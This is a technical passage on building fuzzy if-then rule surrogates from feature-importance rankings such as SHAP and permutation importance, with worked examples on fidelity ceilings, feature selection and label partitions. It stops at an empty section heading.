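# Fuzzy If-Then Rules Built from Feature-Importance Rankings: Methods, Fidelity and Readability

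## From a trained model to a set of fuzzy rules

Fuzzy rule extraction describes a trained prediction model with a list of if-then rules in ordinary words, such as "if glucose is high and body-mass index is high, then predict diabetes". Words such as "high" stand for overlapping ranges with gradual edges, and the full list should give the same or nearly the same answers as the model. Researchers apply the method to black-box models, whose predictions they can obtain but whose workings nobody can usefully read. Examples include neural networks and boosted ensembles of several hundred decision trees. Almost all the published evidence comes from tabular data (one row per patient, loan or email, one column per feature) and from networks that are small by current standards.

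The usual starting point is a ranking of the input features by importance. For a model that predicts diabetes, glucose might come first and body-mass index second. A doctor can do little with this ranking because it doesn't show whether a higher reading raises or lowers the predicted risk, at what level glucose starts to matter, or whether it matters equally in thin and heavy patients. Rules are useful because they include both the direction of an effect and the conditions under which it applies.

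*Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965) introduced sets to which a thing can belong by degrees. Ten years later, *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller* described how Mamdani and Assilian turned a human operator's rules of thumb for running a model steam engine into an automatic controller, which worked far better than they had expected. By the mid-1990s, there was enough work on extracting rules from trained networks for Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) to survey it. In the same year, *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) described TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained network and grows a decision tree from its outputs.

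### Where the ranking comes from

Two scores account for most of the rankings in this literature. Permutation importance, which goes back to Breiman's work on random forests in 2001, measures damage. Shuffle the glucose column, so that each patient receives some other patient's reading, run the model again, and see how much worse its predictions become. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, write the score as a ratio:

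$$\text{reliance} = \frac{\text{expected loss with the feature scrambled}}{\text{expected loss with the feature intact}}$$

Loss here is any measure of prediction error. A ratio of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the error, and a ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature. The ratio can also fall below 1, for instance when a model predicts higher outcomes as a feature increases but the actual outcomes decrease.

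Shuffling creates patients who could hardly exist, such as one with a body-mass index of 19 and a waist of 130 centimetres, and the model's error on them counts toward the importance score. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) argues that permutation methods mislead when features are correlated and the model is flexible, a common situation in medical tables.

SHAP values work on one prediction at a time. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the model's average prediction and divide the difference between that average and the prediction at hand among the features. They use a formula that Shapley devised for sharing out the winnings of a cooperative game:

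$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, and $S$ ranges over every subset that leaves out feature $i$. The term $f(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. A SHAP value is therefore the change in the expected prediction when feature $i$ is added, averaged over all orderings.

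Two features can be added in only two orders, and a feature's SHAP value is the average of what it adds in each. Suppose a model's average predicted risk of diabetes is 0.35. For one patient, the expected prediction is 0.50 given glucose alone, 0.45 given body-mass index alone, and 0.70 given both. Glucose adds 0.15 if it comes first and 0.25 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.20. Body-mass index adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.35, the difference between this patient's prediction of 0.70 and the average of 0.35. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy.

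The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so software approximates the sum. One common shortcut treats the features as independent and fills in the unknown ones without regard to the known ones, which again produces impossible patients.

To turn SHAP values for single predictions into a feature ranking, analysts average each feature's absolute SHAP values over the data set. They use absolute values because signed ones can cancel out. In a linear model with independent features, for example, the SHAP value of a feature is its weight times the difference between its value and the mean, $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, which averages to zero for every feature. Taking absolute values avoids this but discards the direction of each feature's effect, which the individual SHAP values contain. Two features with the same spread, one with weight +2 and the other with weight −2, therefore receive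 the same score.

### Degrees, words and firing strength

A fuzzy set has a membership function, a curve that gives each value a degree of membership between 0 and 1. Zadeh's example was the set of numbers much greater than 1, to which 10 might belong to degree 0.2, 100 to degree 0.95 and 500 fully. These degrees are a matter of judgement, and Zadeh stressed that they have nothing to do with probability. If a glucose reading is "medium" to degree 0.75, we know the reading exactly, and 0.75 is how well the word "medium" fits it.

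In a rule, each word, or label, names one fuzzy set on one feature, and all the sets on a feature together form its partition. The simplest membership function is a triangle with feet at $a$ and $c$ and its peak at $b$:

$$\mu(x) = \max\left(0,\ \min\left(\frac{x-a}{b-a},\ \frac{c-x}{c-b}\right)\right)$$

In an invented example, the glucose labels "low", "medium" and "high" peak at 80, 120 and 160, and the same labels for body-mass index peak at 20, 28 and 36. Each triangle reaches zero where its neighbour peaks, and the outermost sets stay at 1 beyond their peaks. A patient's glucose reading of 130 lies a quarter of the way from 120 to 160, so it is "medium" to degree 0.75 and "high" to degree 0.25. The patient's body-mass index of 34 lies three quarters of the way from 28 to 36, so it is "medium" to degree 0.25 and "high" to degree 0.75. Both values are "low" to degree 0.

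A rule has one condition, or antecedent, for each feature it mentions, and its firing strength is the degree to which an input satisfies all of them together. Combining the degrees requires a function that plays the part of "and", which the literature calls a t-norm. The order and grouping of the degrees must make no difference to the result, raising a degree must never lower it, and combining a degree with 1 must leave that degree unchanged. The minimum and the product both qualify. Zadeh defined the intersection of two fuzzy sets by the minimum and mentioned the product as an alternative that never exceeds it. Three labels on each of two features allow nine rules, of which four fire for this patient:

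| Glucose | Body-mass index | Product | Minimum | Consequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium (0.75) | medium (0.25) | 0.1875 | 0.25 | no |
| medium (0.75) | high (0.75) | 0.5625 | 0.75 | yes |
| high (0.25) | medium (0.25) | 0.0625 | 0.25 | yes |
| high (0.25) | high (0.75) | 0.1875 | 0.25 | yes |

The minimum gives three of the four rules the same strength, although one fits the patient poorly on both conditions and the other two on only one. In *Fuzzy Rule-Based Explanations for Tabular Black-Box Classifiers*, Tekin (2026) prefers the product because it separates them.

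Weighted voting turns the four rules into one answer by adding each rule's firing strength to the total for its class. When the product gives the firing strengths, "yes" collects 0.5625 + 0.0625 + 0.1875 = 0.8125 and "no" collects 0.1875, so the rule base predicts "yes". The two totals add up to 1 only because the membership degrees on each feature do, and 0.8125 is not an estimate of the patient's risk.

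The alternative is to let the strongest rule decide alone. This makes no difference here, but it does for a second patient with a glucose reading of 136 and a body-mass index of 31.2. Both values are "medium" to degree 0.6 and "high" to degree 0.4, so the four rules have strengths of 0.36, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16. The strongest rule, medium-medium, gives "no", but "yes" wins a vote by 0.64 to 0.36. Fernandez-Peralta, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2025), in *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers*, regard the single-rule version as easier to interpret because one rule accounts for each prediction. Cordón, del Jesus and Herrera (1999), in *A proposal on reasoning methods in fuzzy rule-based classification systems*, object that it wastes what the other rules contribute and in effect cuts each feature into plain intervals. On a well-known set of 150 iris flowers, their simplest rules classified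 88.25% of the test flowers correctly when the strongest rule decided and 92.88% when the votes were added. This is fairly weak evidence for voting, since each of the five random splits had 45 test flowers and the difference is about two flowers per split.

Many systems also weight each vote by the rule's confidence, meaning how often its consequent holds among the cases it applies to. For fuzzy rules, confidence is a ratio of sums:

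$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\text{total firing strength over cases of the rule's class}}{\text{total firing strength over all cases}}$$

Tekin multiplies firing strength by the square of the rule's confidence. Suppose the medium-medium rule has a confidence of 0.9 and the other three have 0.6. For the second patient, "no" then beats "yes" by about 0.29 to 0.23. With unsquared confidence, "yes" would win by about 0.38 to 0.32. Squaring can therefore change a prediction without anyone reading the rules noticing. Such reversals must be rare or cancel out, because Tekin found the same average agreement with the black-box model (0.893) with squared and unsquared confidence.

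Although the fuzzy sets have gradual edges, the final answer is still a definite class that changes at a definite point. In the unweighted example, a patient with a body-mass index of 28 moves from "no" to "yes" as glucose passes 140, and a patient with an index of 30 does so at about 133. A reader can't get those numbers from the words "medium" and "high" alone. Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues show that one can always calculate them and rewrite a fuzzy classifier as ordinary rules with exactly the same boundaries, though the list of rules may be much longer.

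### What comes after "then"

The "then" part of a rule, its consequent, comes in three main forms. In a Mamdani rule, which descends from the steam-engine controller, the consequent is another fuzzy set, as in "if glucose is high and body-mass index is high, then risk is high". Each rule contributes its output set to the extent that it fires. Defuzzification then merges the contributions and reduces them to one number, often the centre of gravity of the merged shape.

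For classification, the consequent can be just a class, as in the table above. Cordón and colleagues distinguish a plain class, a class with a degree of certainty (the same ratio as the confidence just defined), and a list of certainties for all classes. The list carries the most information but is the least like something a person would say.

The remaining form is called Takagi-Sugeno-Kang, or TSK. *Fuzzy identification of systems and its applications to modeling and control* (Takagi and Sugeno, 1985) kept the fuzzy words in the "if" part but made the consequent a linear function of the inputs, for example "then risk = $p$ × glucose + $q$ × body-mass index + $r$". The output is the average of the rules' outputs, weighted by firing strength. If the four rules in the table had linear consequents that came to 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 for the first patient, the predicted risk would be about 0.51.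 According to *Decision Support Systems Using Intelligent Paradigms*, a TSK system usually needs fewer rules than a Mamdani system because each rule can follow a slope.

TSK rules are less readable. *Interpretable Fuzzy Inference for UAV Target Tracking Using Bounding-Box Geometry* (2026) builds a controller for a target-following drone in both forms, using the same 27 combinations of words (left, center or right; far, mid or near; wide, normal or tall). Each Mamdani rule has one word after "then", while each TSK rule has a linear function with four learned coefficients, for 108 in all. *FRULER* (2015), which presents a method for learning TSK rules, concedes that they are harder to follow in plain language than Mamdani rules, but argues that a linear formula still makes the relation between inputs and output easy to grasp. That seems fair for a reader who is comfortable with coefficients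 and has only two or three features to consider. For a classifier, rules with a class as consequent are the natural choice, and most methods for explaining classifiers use them.

### The steps in order

A rule base is the full set of rules together with the procedure that combines them. Building one from a black-box model takes roughly the following steps.

1. Run the model on a data set and record its predictions.
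2. Rank the features by importance and keep the first few. Three labels on each of eight features would allow 6,561 different combinations, against nine for two features. The discarded features may of course have mattered to some predictions.
3. Divide each remaining feature into fuzzy sets and give each set a label.
4. Form candidate rules from combinations of labels, and give each rule the class that the model predicts most often, weighted by firing strength, for the cases that match it.
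5. Discard rules with little support (too few cases match them) or low confidence, and remove antecedents that make no difference.
6. Choose how the surviving rules combine, decide what to predict when none of them fires, and compare the result with the model on cases that played no part in building the rules.

Published methods differ in the order of their steps and the tools they use. Tekin, for example, divides the features into fuzzy sets before selecting any, and ranks them by how much information each carries about the model's predictions rather than by SHAP values.

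The set of fuzzy rules is a global explanation, meant to describe the model's behavior for every input. A local explanation, such as one based on SHAP values, accounts for a single prediction. The rules that fire for one patient can also serve as a local explanation of that patient's result, provided that the rule base's output matches the model's for that patient.

### An imitation or a second predictor

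In step 4, the class of each rule comes from the model's predictions, so the rules form a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the black-box model. If the program is given the true classes recorded in the data instead, it still runs and prints rules that look much the same, but those rules form a second predictor of diabetes. This predictor may be good, and may even deserve to replace the black-box model, but it does not explain that model. Cordón and colleagues trained rule bases on true classes, one of them using 768 diabetes cases with eight variables each. They were building classifiers and had no other model to explain.

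Two accurate predictors of the same thing can work in different ways and even give different answers. If two yes-or-no classifiers each classify 80 of 100 patients correctly, their errors can fall on entirely different patients, in which case they disagree about 40. Fisher and colleagues point out that models that predict almost equally well can also rely on quite different features. An importance ranking computed from a neural network therefore does not carry over to a rule base trained separately on the same patients, however well both perform.

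Fidelity is the agreement between the rules' predictions and the black-box model's predictions, and it can be scored in several ways. Accuracy is the agreement between predictions and the true classes or values. Coverage, the share of cases to which the rules apply, is also needed because a handful of rules can agree perfectly with a model on the few cases they reach. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) defines fidelity by how well an explanation method mimics the black box. In 1995, Craven and Shavlik had already sought a comprehensible description that classifies cases as the network does.

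A faithful surrogate copies the model's mistakes. If a model wrongly predicts "no" for young patients with high glucose, the surrogate will contain a rule that does the same. That rule makes the surrogate less accurate, but an auditor would want to find it. Tekin therefore scores the rules by how well they match the model's predictions and reports the model's own accuracy separately.

One of Tekin's data sets contains the records behind COMPAS, a commercial system for predicting whether offenders in the United States will reoffend. Tekin left race among the inputs to the black-box models, and some of the high-confidence rules extracted from them had race as an antecedent. Such a rule shows a possible reliance on race in one readable line, which no one could have got from the weights of a network. But the rules reproduce only the model's outputs, and race is correlated with other columns in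 such records. A rule can therefore match the model's predictions by using race where the model uses a correlated feature. The risk of this is greatest when the ranking left that feature out.

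## Choosing which features the rules may use

A rule base over $k$ features with $K$ labels each can contain up to $K^k$ full-length rules, one for each combination of labels. Seven features allow 2,187 rules with three labels each and 78,125 with five. A spam filter with 57 inputs and three labels on each would allow about $1.6 \times 10^{27}$, which is too many for anyone to read or for any data set to cover. Even for a data set of 768 patients with eight measurements, three labels per measurement allow 6,561 rules, most of which would match hardly any patients.

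Most methods keep only a few features. This choice limits how closely the rules can match the model, however well the later steps go.

### How many features to keep

The simplest policy is to keep the top three features. With three labels each, they allow 27 rules. This cutoff does not depend on how importance is spread across the features, so it may exclude a fourth feature that matters nearly as much as the third.

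A cumulative threshold adapts the number of features to the spread of the importance scores. The analyst adds features in order of importance until their scores reach, say, 90% of the total, or until the number of features reaches a cap that keeps the rules manageable. If five features hold 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8% of the total, the 90% threshold keeps the first four, and a cap of three would drop the fourth. However, mean absolute SHAP values do not add up to the variance of the model's output, so features with 90% of the total score may account for far less than 90% of that variance.

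Tekin ties the number to the amount of data:

$$k = \min\bigl(D,\ \max(\lfloor \log_3 N \rfloor,\ 4),\ 7\bigr)$$

Here $D$ is the number of available features and $N$ the number of cases used to build the rules. The term $\lfloor \log_3 N \rfloor$ is the largest $k$ for which $3^k$ does not exceed $N$, so with three labels per feature there is on average at least one case per possible rule. For example, 600 cases allow five features, because 600 lies between $3^5 = 243$ and $3^6 = 729$. The cap of seven comes from the psychologist George Miller's estimate of how many items people can hold in short-term memory. The choice of four as the minimum made little difference on five test data sets, where minimums of three, four and five gave average fidelities of 0.893, 0.893 and 0.896.

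On Tekin's twelve classification data sets, $k$ ranges from 4 to 7. Some of these values fit the formula only if $N$ counts the whole data set. For example, Tekin lists six features for the 768 diabetes patients, but the formula would allow only five if $N$ counted just the two thirds of patients used to build the rules in each round.

Tekin also ranks the features differently, by fuzzy mutual information with the model's predictions:

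$$\tilde I(X_j;Y)=\sum_{s,c}\tilde p(s,c)\,\log_2\frac{\tilde p(s,c)}{\tilde p(s)\,p(c)}$$

The sum runs over the labels $s$ on feature $j$ and the classes $c$ that the model predicts. $\tilde p(s,c)$ is the sum of the degrees to which the cases in class $c$ belong to $s$, divided by the number of all cases. The score is zero if knowing the label does not change the odds of any class. It is quick to compute and uses the same labels as the rules, but it measures each feature alone, so it misses effects that depend on two features together. It is also high for a feature that the model ignores if that feature is correlated with one the model uses. This is how race could enter the rules for a model that does not use it.

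Limiting the length of each rule allows the rules to draw on more features. With 20 features, three labels per feature and at most three antecedents per rule, there are 32,550 possible "if" parts, which a rule-mining algorithm can search. If every rule had to mention all 20 features, there would be about 3.5 billion.

The feature set can be cut much further than this. In *Interpreting Black-box Machine Learning Models for High Dimensional Datasets*, Karim, Shajalal and colleagues (2022) worked with data sets of 54 to 20,531 features. They trained a deep network on all the features, used its attention weights to pick the most important ones, and trained tree-based models on those alone. The resulting rules agreed with the network on 86% to 94% of test cases. However, the tree-based models learned from the true classes, so they are separate predictors rather than surrogates for the network.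 Accurate predictors of the same classes agree on most cases anyway, so the agreement is mainly evidence that the selected features suffice for the task.

### Six scores from the same SHAP values

An analyst who ranks features by SHAP values must combine each feature's values into one score. The mean absolute value is the usual choice, but there are at least five others. The table shows all six scores for invented SHAP values covering three features and four predictions. "Frequency" counts how often a feature is among the most important for a prediction. In this table, it counts how often the feature ranks first.

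| Feature | SHAP values | Frequency | Mean | Mean absolute | Highest | Largest absolute | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20, −0.20, 0.20, −0.20 | 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| B | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.60 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| C | 0, 0, −0.50, 0 | 1 | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

Feature A ranks first by frequency and mean absolute value. B ranks first by mean, highest value and largest absolute value. C ranks first by lowest value because it has the most negative number.

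The plain mean of a feature's SHAP values is a poor way to rank features because, when features are independent, positive and negative values cancel out in any model, linear or not. In practice, any nonzero mean comes from correlations between features and from sampling error.

Ranking features by their lowest value picks out those that push some prediction strongly downwards, which in a spam filter means towards "not spam". For a small neural network trained on 4,601 emails with 57 features, the top-20 list by lowest value contains six features that appear on none of the other five lists. They include the frequencies of "telnet" and "technology", plausible words in the work emails of the Hewlett-Packard employees who compiled the data. The list by highest value has three unique features, the two lists based on means have one each, and the remaining two have none. The gap is wider for a network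 that detects phishing links from 87 features: 11 of the 20 features chosen by lowest value appear on no other list. A list based on a single score can therefore lack features that the rules for one class need.

### The best that any rules could do

Suppose the rules may use only the features in a set $S$. Two cases with the same values on those features then get the same answer from the rules, even if the model treats them differently. For each combination of values $X_S$, the best possible answer is the class that the model predicts most often for such cases. This gives a ceiling on fidelity:

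$$\text{fidelity} \le \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_c P\bigl(f(X)=c \mid X_S\bigr)\Bigr]$$

A model might predict diabetes only if glucose and body-mass index are both high. Suppose half of the patients have high glucose and, independently, 80% have a high body-mass index. Rules that use only glucose can predict "no" when it is low, which always matches the model, and "yes" when it is high, which matches 80% of the time. They can therefore match the model for at most 90% of patients. Rules that use only body-mass index can match it for at most 60%, no better than a single rule that always predicts "no". Glucose is far more useful to the rules than body-mass index, even though the model requires both to be high before it predicts diabetes.

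For numeric outputs, the usual measure of fidelity is $R^2$, the share of the variance in the model's output that the rules reproduce. Let $g(X_S)$ be the rules' output. Its mean squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-g)^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(f\mid X_S)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mathbb{E}[f\mid X_S]-g)^2\bigr]$$

The first part is the variation among cases that look identical to the rules, and no choice of $g$ can reduce it. The second part vanishes if the rules always give the model's average output for such cases. Dividing by the total variance, which equals $\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[f\mid X_S]) + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(f\mid X_S)]$, gives

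$$R^2 \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f\mid X_S]\bigr)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

This ratio is called the closed Sobol index of $S$ in sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's output varies with its inputs. Both ceilings hold for any labels and any number of rules, but real rule bases usually stay below them because a few overlapping labels cannot reproduce every pattern.

### Two rankings that select the wrong pair

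Two small models show how a SHAP ranking can miss the best features. In both, each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the SHAP values are interventional (computed with the common shortcut of treating the features as independent).

The first model is $f = 2x_1 + 2x_2 + 1.5x_3$, where $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, as when a table records the same test result twice. Because the model is linear and every input lies 0.5 from its mean, the mean absolute SHAP values are half the weights, or 1, 1 and 0.75. The two duplicates therefore rank highest. Since $x_2$ equals $x_1$, the model simplifies to $4x_1 + 1.5x_3$. A fair 0-or-1 input has a variance of 0.25, so the two terms have variances of 4 and 0.5625. Rules that use only the duplicates can reach an $R^2$ of at most 4/4.5625, or 0.877, while rules that use $x_1$ and $x_3$ can match the model exactly.

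The second model is $f = \mathrm{XOR}(x_1, x_2) + 0.6x_3$ with independent inputs. XOR is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Knowing $x_1$ alone leaves the expected value of the XOR term at 0.5, so whichever XOR input is added first contributes nothing, and the second contributes 0.5 or −0.5. Averaged over the orderings, each has an absolute SHAP value of 0.25. $x_3$ has 0.3, so it ranks first. A top-two list therefore holds $x_3$ and one XOR input, which is useless without the other. The XOR term has a variance of 0.25 and the $x_3$ term 0.09, so rules using this list can explain at most 0.09/0.34, or 0.265, of the variance. Rules using both XOR inputs could explain 0.735.

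| Model | Mean absolute SHAP values | Top two | Ceiling | Best two | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1 + 2x_2 + 1.5x_3$, $x_2 = x_1$ | 1, 1, 0.75 | $x_1$, $x_2$ | 0.877 | $x_1$, $x_3$ | 1 |
| $\mathrm{XOR}(x_1,x_2) + 0.6x_3$ | 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 | $x_3$, $x_1$ or $x_2$ | 0.265 | $x_1$, $x_2$ | 0.735 |

The top two features account for 73% of the total SHAP score in the first model and 69% in the second, but they explain at most 88% of the variance in the first and 26% in the second. A 90% threshold would keep all three features in both models unless the number of features were capped at two.

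Permutation importance picks the right pair in the second model but, like SHAP, picks the duplicates in the first. Shuffling $x_1$, $x_2$ or $x_3$ changes the output by a mean square of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.18 respectively in the second model, and by 2, 2 and 1.125 in the first. Mutual information with the output finds the right pair in neither model. In the first, every output value corresponds to a single combination of inputs, so all three features tie and the score doesn't separate the duplicates from the best pair. In the second, each XOR partner scores zero and $x_3$ comes first. In a test on synthetic XOR data, Tekin's rules agreed with a random forest on only 73.6% of cases, although Tekin attributes this to cutting each feature separately and not to the ranking.

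### Letting the ranking steer the rules

An analyst can also use the ranking to decide which features to try first in a rule, without excluding the rest. In *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model*, Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski (2024) did this for rules with sharp conditions, such as "glucose is at least 140". Their algorithm builds one rule for each training case. It begins with conditions on the most important feature, then also considers the second, and so on down the ranking, choosing the conditions that make the rule most precise. It then removes conditions the rule does not need.

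They tested the method on 30 data sets with 3 to 561 features, using random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines as black-box models. To measure how much a rule and the model relied on the same features, they compared the rule's features with an equal number from the top of the model's ranking, and divided the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one. The average overlap, which varied with the type of model, was 0.18 to 0.25 without guidance and 0.68 to 0.76 with it. Part of this gain is automatic, because they used the same ranking to guide the rules and to measure the overlap.

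On test data, the unguided rules agreed with the models at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, they mostly used features that were not at the top of the model's ranking. Rules can evidently have high fidelity and still mislead readers about which features the model relies on.

Using importance rankings to choose features lowered the rules' agreement with the model. The loss was small when Kozielski and colleagues used a separate SHAP ranking for each prediction, and clearly larger when they used one permutation ranking for all the rules. This is probably because a single ranking adds features to rules for cases where those features matter little.

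*An Interpretable Rule Creation Method for Black-Box Models based on Surrogate Trees* (Parrón Verdasco and García-Cuesta, 2024) presents SRules, which uses the ranking to order the splits in a decision tree. The tree splits on the most important feature first, then on the next most important at each level below, and SRules turns the statistically significant branches into rules. Splitting in this order handles interactions well. For the XOR model above, a tree that splits on $x_3$, then $x_1$, then $x_2$ has eight branches and matches the model exactly, because it splits on $x_1$ even though that split alone does not improve the fit. But the number of branches can double with each feature, so SRules still drops features below a minimum importance. It also accepts only yes-or-no inputs.

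On six data sets and four types of tree ensemble, SRules produced about 11 rules on average, which covered 60% of cases. A recursive version, which runs the method again on the uncovered cases, covered 73% with about 17 rules. Average F1 scores on the covered cases were 89% for the original version and 91% for the recursive one. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found. Parrón Verdasco and García-Cuesta computed it against the true classes, so it measures accuracy rather than fidelity. The scores also overstate how well the method performs overall, because it deliberately leaves out cases that it can't classify well.

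### Shapley values as importance scores

The XOR model illustrates a known weakness of Shapley values. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that they are of little use for models that are not sums of separate effects. If a model multiplies $d$ independent features that each have a mean of zero, every feature gets the same Shapley value, $f(x)/d$, whatever its own value is. If 0 and 1 are recoded as −1 and 1, XOR is such a product of two features, apart from a constant and a change of scale.

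The usual defence of Shapley values is that only their formula satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. For example, a feature that adds nothing to any subset must score zero, and a feature's score in the sum of two games must equal the sum of its scores in each. *Feature Importance* (2023) argues that these conditions suit the players in a cooperative game, but that nobody has shown why importance should be additive when features interact. It also argues that a Shapley value of, say, 7.2 has no clear meaning. A ceiling of 0.877 is easier to interpret because it is a share of variance.

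*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) adds that Shapley values can give importance to irrelevant features, which undermines their use for selection. Whether this happens depends on what is divided among the features. If predictive power is divided, a copy of a useful feature gets half the credit even if the model ignores it. Interventional SHAP values divide the model's output instead, so an ignored feature gets exactly zero. The duplicates in the first model are a different problem, because that model uses both.

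*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) make the harsher criticism that, for a single prediction, logically irrelevant features can have larger Shapley values than relevant ones. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to a set of features whose values guarantee that prediction, and removing any feature from the set would lose the guarantee.

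For example, suppose a model outputs 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it outputs 0 if $x_2 = 1$ and 4 if $x_2 = 0$. If the inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average output is 1.5. When both inputs are 1, the value of $x_1$ alone guarantees the output of 1, so $x_2$ is irrelevant. Yet $x_1$ changes the expected output by −0.5 if it is added first and by +0.5 if it is added second, so its SHAP value, the average of the two, is 0, while the SHAP value of $x_2$ is −0.5.

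One reply is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this reply, arguing that the values would mislead people whatever else they measured, and that earlier work had promised a score of zero for any feature that doesn't influence the prediction. But the reply seems right about the example, since $x_2$ does influence the model whenever $x_1$ is 0. The average over all four possible inputs is also reasonable. The mean absolute SHAP values are 0.5 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, and if the rules could use only one feature, $x_2$ would give the higher ceiling (0.44 against 0.11). The criticism therefore applies more to using SHAP values to explain a single prediction than to using their averages to choose features.

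The averages can also put a feature the model uses at the bottom of the ranking. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, construct a model that clearly depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero for every case in the data. All the cases lie on a ring in a plane, but interventional SHAP also evaluates the model at points off the ring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the outputs at those points so that the feature's contributions cancel. They note that earlier research also exploited the model's outputs at points outside the data to make an unfair model look fair. In an audit, a ranking like this could keep a feature such as race out of the rules even though the model uses it.

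Their remedy is to shuffle every column of the data table independently before computing the SHAP values. They prove that a feature with a small mean absolute SHAP value on the shuffled table is safe to discard. The result also holds for values from KernelSHAP, the most popular approximation method, however inaccurate the approximation is. But it doesn't help choose among features with large scores, and all the scores are large in both of the three-input models above.

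*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes a family of methods that search for the best set of features rather than score each feature separately, which suits a rule base better. Unlike the Shapley conditions, the conditions these methods satisfy are too weak to single out one method, so the analyst must decide what "best" means. For fuzzy rules, a natural criterion is the ceiling on fidelity.

### Checking a selection

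The ceiling that the selected features place on fidelity can be estimated by training a flexible model, such as a boosted tree ensemble, to predict the black-box model's outputs from those features alone, then measuring how often the two models agree on held-out cases. The estimate usually falls a little below the true ceiling because the flexible model is imperfect. If the rules match the black-box model on 84% of cases and the flexible model reaches only 85%, the rules probably need other features. If the flexible model reaches 96%, the features are adequate and the problem lies in the labels or the rules. Both figures should be compared with the share of cases that receive the black-box model's most common prediction, because a rule base could match that share without using any features.

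The same procedure can make the final selection. It starts with, say, the top 20 features and retrains the flexible model with each one left out in turn. It then removes the feature whose absence worsens the fit least, and repeats. Getting from 20 features to five takes 195 retrainings, which is practical for most tabular data. In the two three-input models, this procedure finds the best pair by dropping one of the copies from the first and $x_3$ from the second. Adding features one by one from an empty set would fail on the second model, because neither XOR partner improves the fit until the other is present.

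Removing only one feature per round is important. *Feature Importance* warns that correlation distorts both Shapley values and scores based on leaving a feature out. In the first model, removing either copy alone does not lower the ceiling, but removing both lowers it to 0.123.

The ranking may also be unstable. In *Feature importance in machine learning models*, Rengasamy, Mase and colleagues (2022) point out that importance scores change with the type of model, the scoring method and the sample of data. They compute scores for many combinations of these and use fuzzy rules to combine the scores into a rating of low, moderate or high importance. Those rules describe how important the features are, not how a model makes its predictions. Pooling several types of model is useful for learning about the data, but anyone explaining one model should keep it fixed and vary only the sample and the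 scoring method.

One simple test is to draw 100 random resamples of the cases, rank the features on each, and count how often each feature makes the list. A feature that appears 95 times is a secure choice, while one that appears 55 times probably alternates with another feature. The analyst can then estimate the fidelity ceiling with each of the two and keep the one that gives the higher ceiling or, if the ceilings are equal, the one that readers will find easier to understand.

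## Dividing each feature into words

Each selected feature needs a partition, which determines what the words in the rules mean and where the rules' predictions can change. If a model's predictions change at a glucose reading of 140 but the partition changes from "medium" to "high" at 145, rules about glucose will tend to be wrong for patients with readings in between.

### Conditions for meaningful labels

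Mathematically, almost any curve between 0 and 1 can serve as a membership function, including many that no word would fit. Alonso, Castiello and Mencar, in *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems*, list the conditions that make labels meaningful. Each label needs at least one value that belongs to it fully. Its membership function must also be convex, which *A Formal Model of Interpretability of Linguistic Variables* defines as follows for any values $x \le y \le z$:

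$$\mu(y) \ge \min\bigl(\mu(x), \mu(z)\bigr)$$

In other words, if 150 and 170 are both "high", 160 must be "high" too.

Other conditions apply to the partition as a whole. The labels must follow the order their words imply, with "low" before "medium". Every value must belong to at least one label to a minimum degree, usually 0.5 (coverage), and the labels must be far enough apart to express different ideas (distinguishability). Each feature should have few enough labels for a reader to remember, usually three to five and at most nine.

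Coverage requires labels to overlap, but overlap makes them harder to distinguish. The usual compromise is to have neighbouring labels cross where both have a degree of 0.5. This happens if the degrees at every value add up to 1 and no more than two labels overlap anywhere. These conditions also ensure coverage, because the larger of two degrees that add up to 1 is at least 0.5.

Triangles have both properties if each one reaches zero at its neighbours' peaks. The peaks alone then determine the partition, and neighbouring triangles cross halfway between their peaks. Most of the methods below therefore choose where to put the peaks.

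### Labels from experts and from the data

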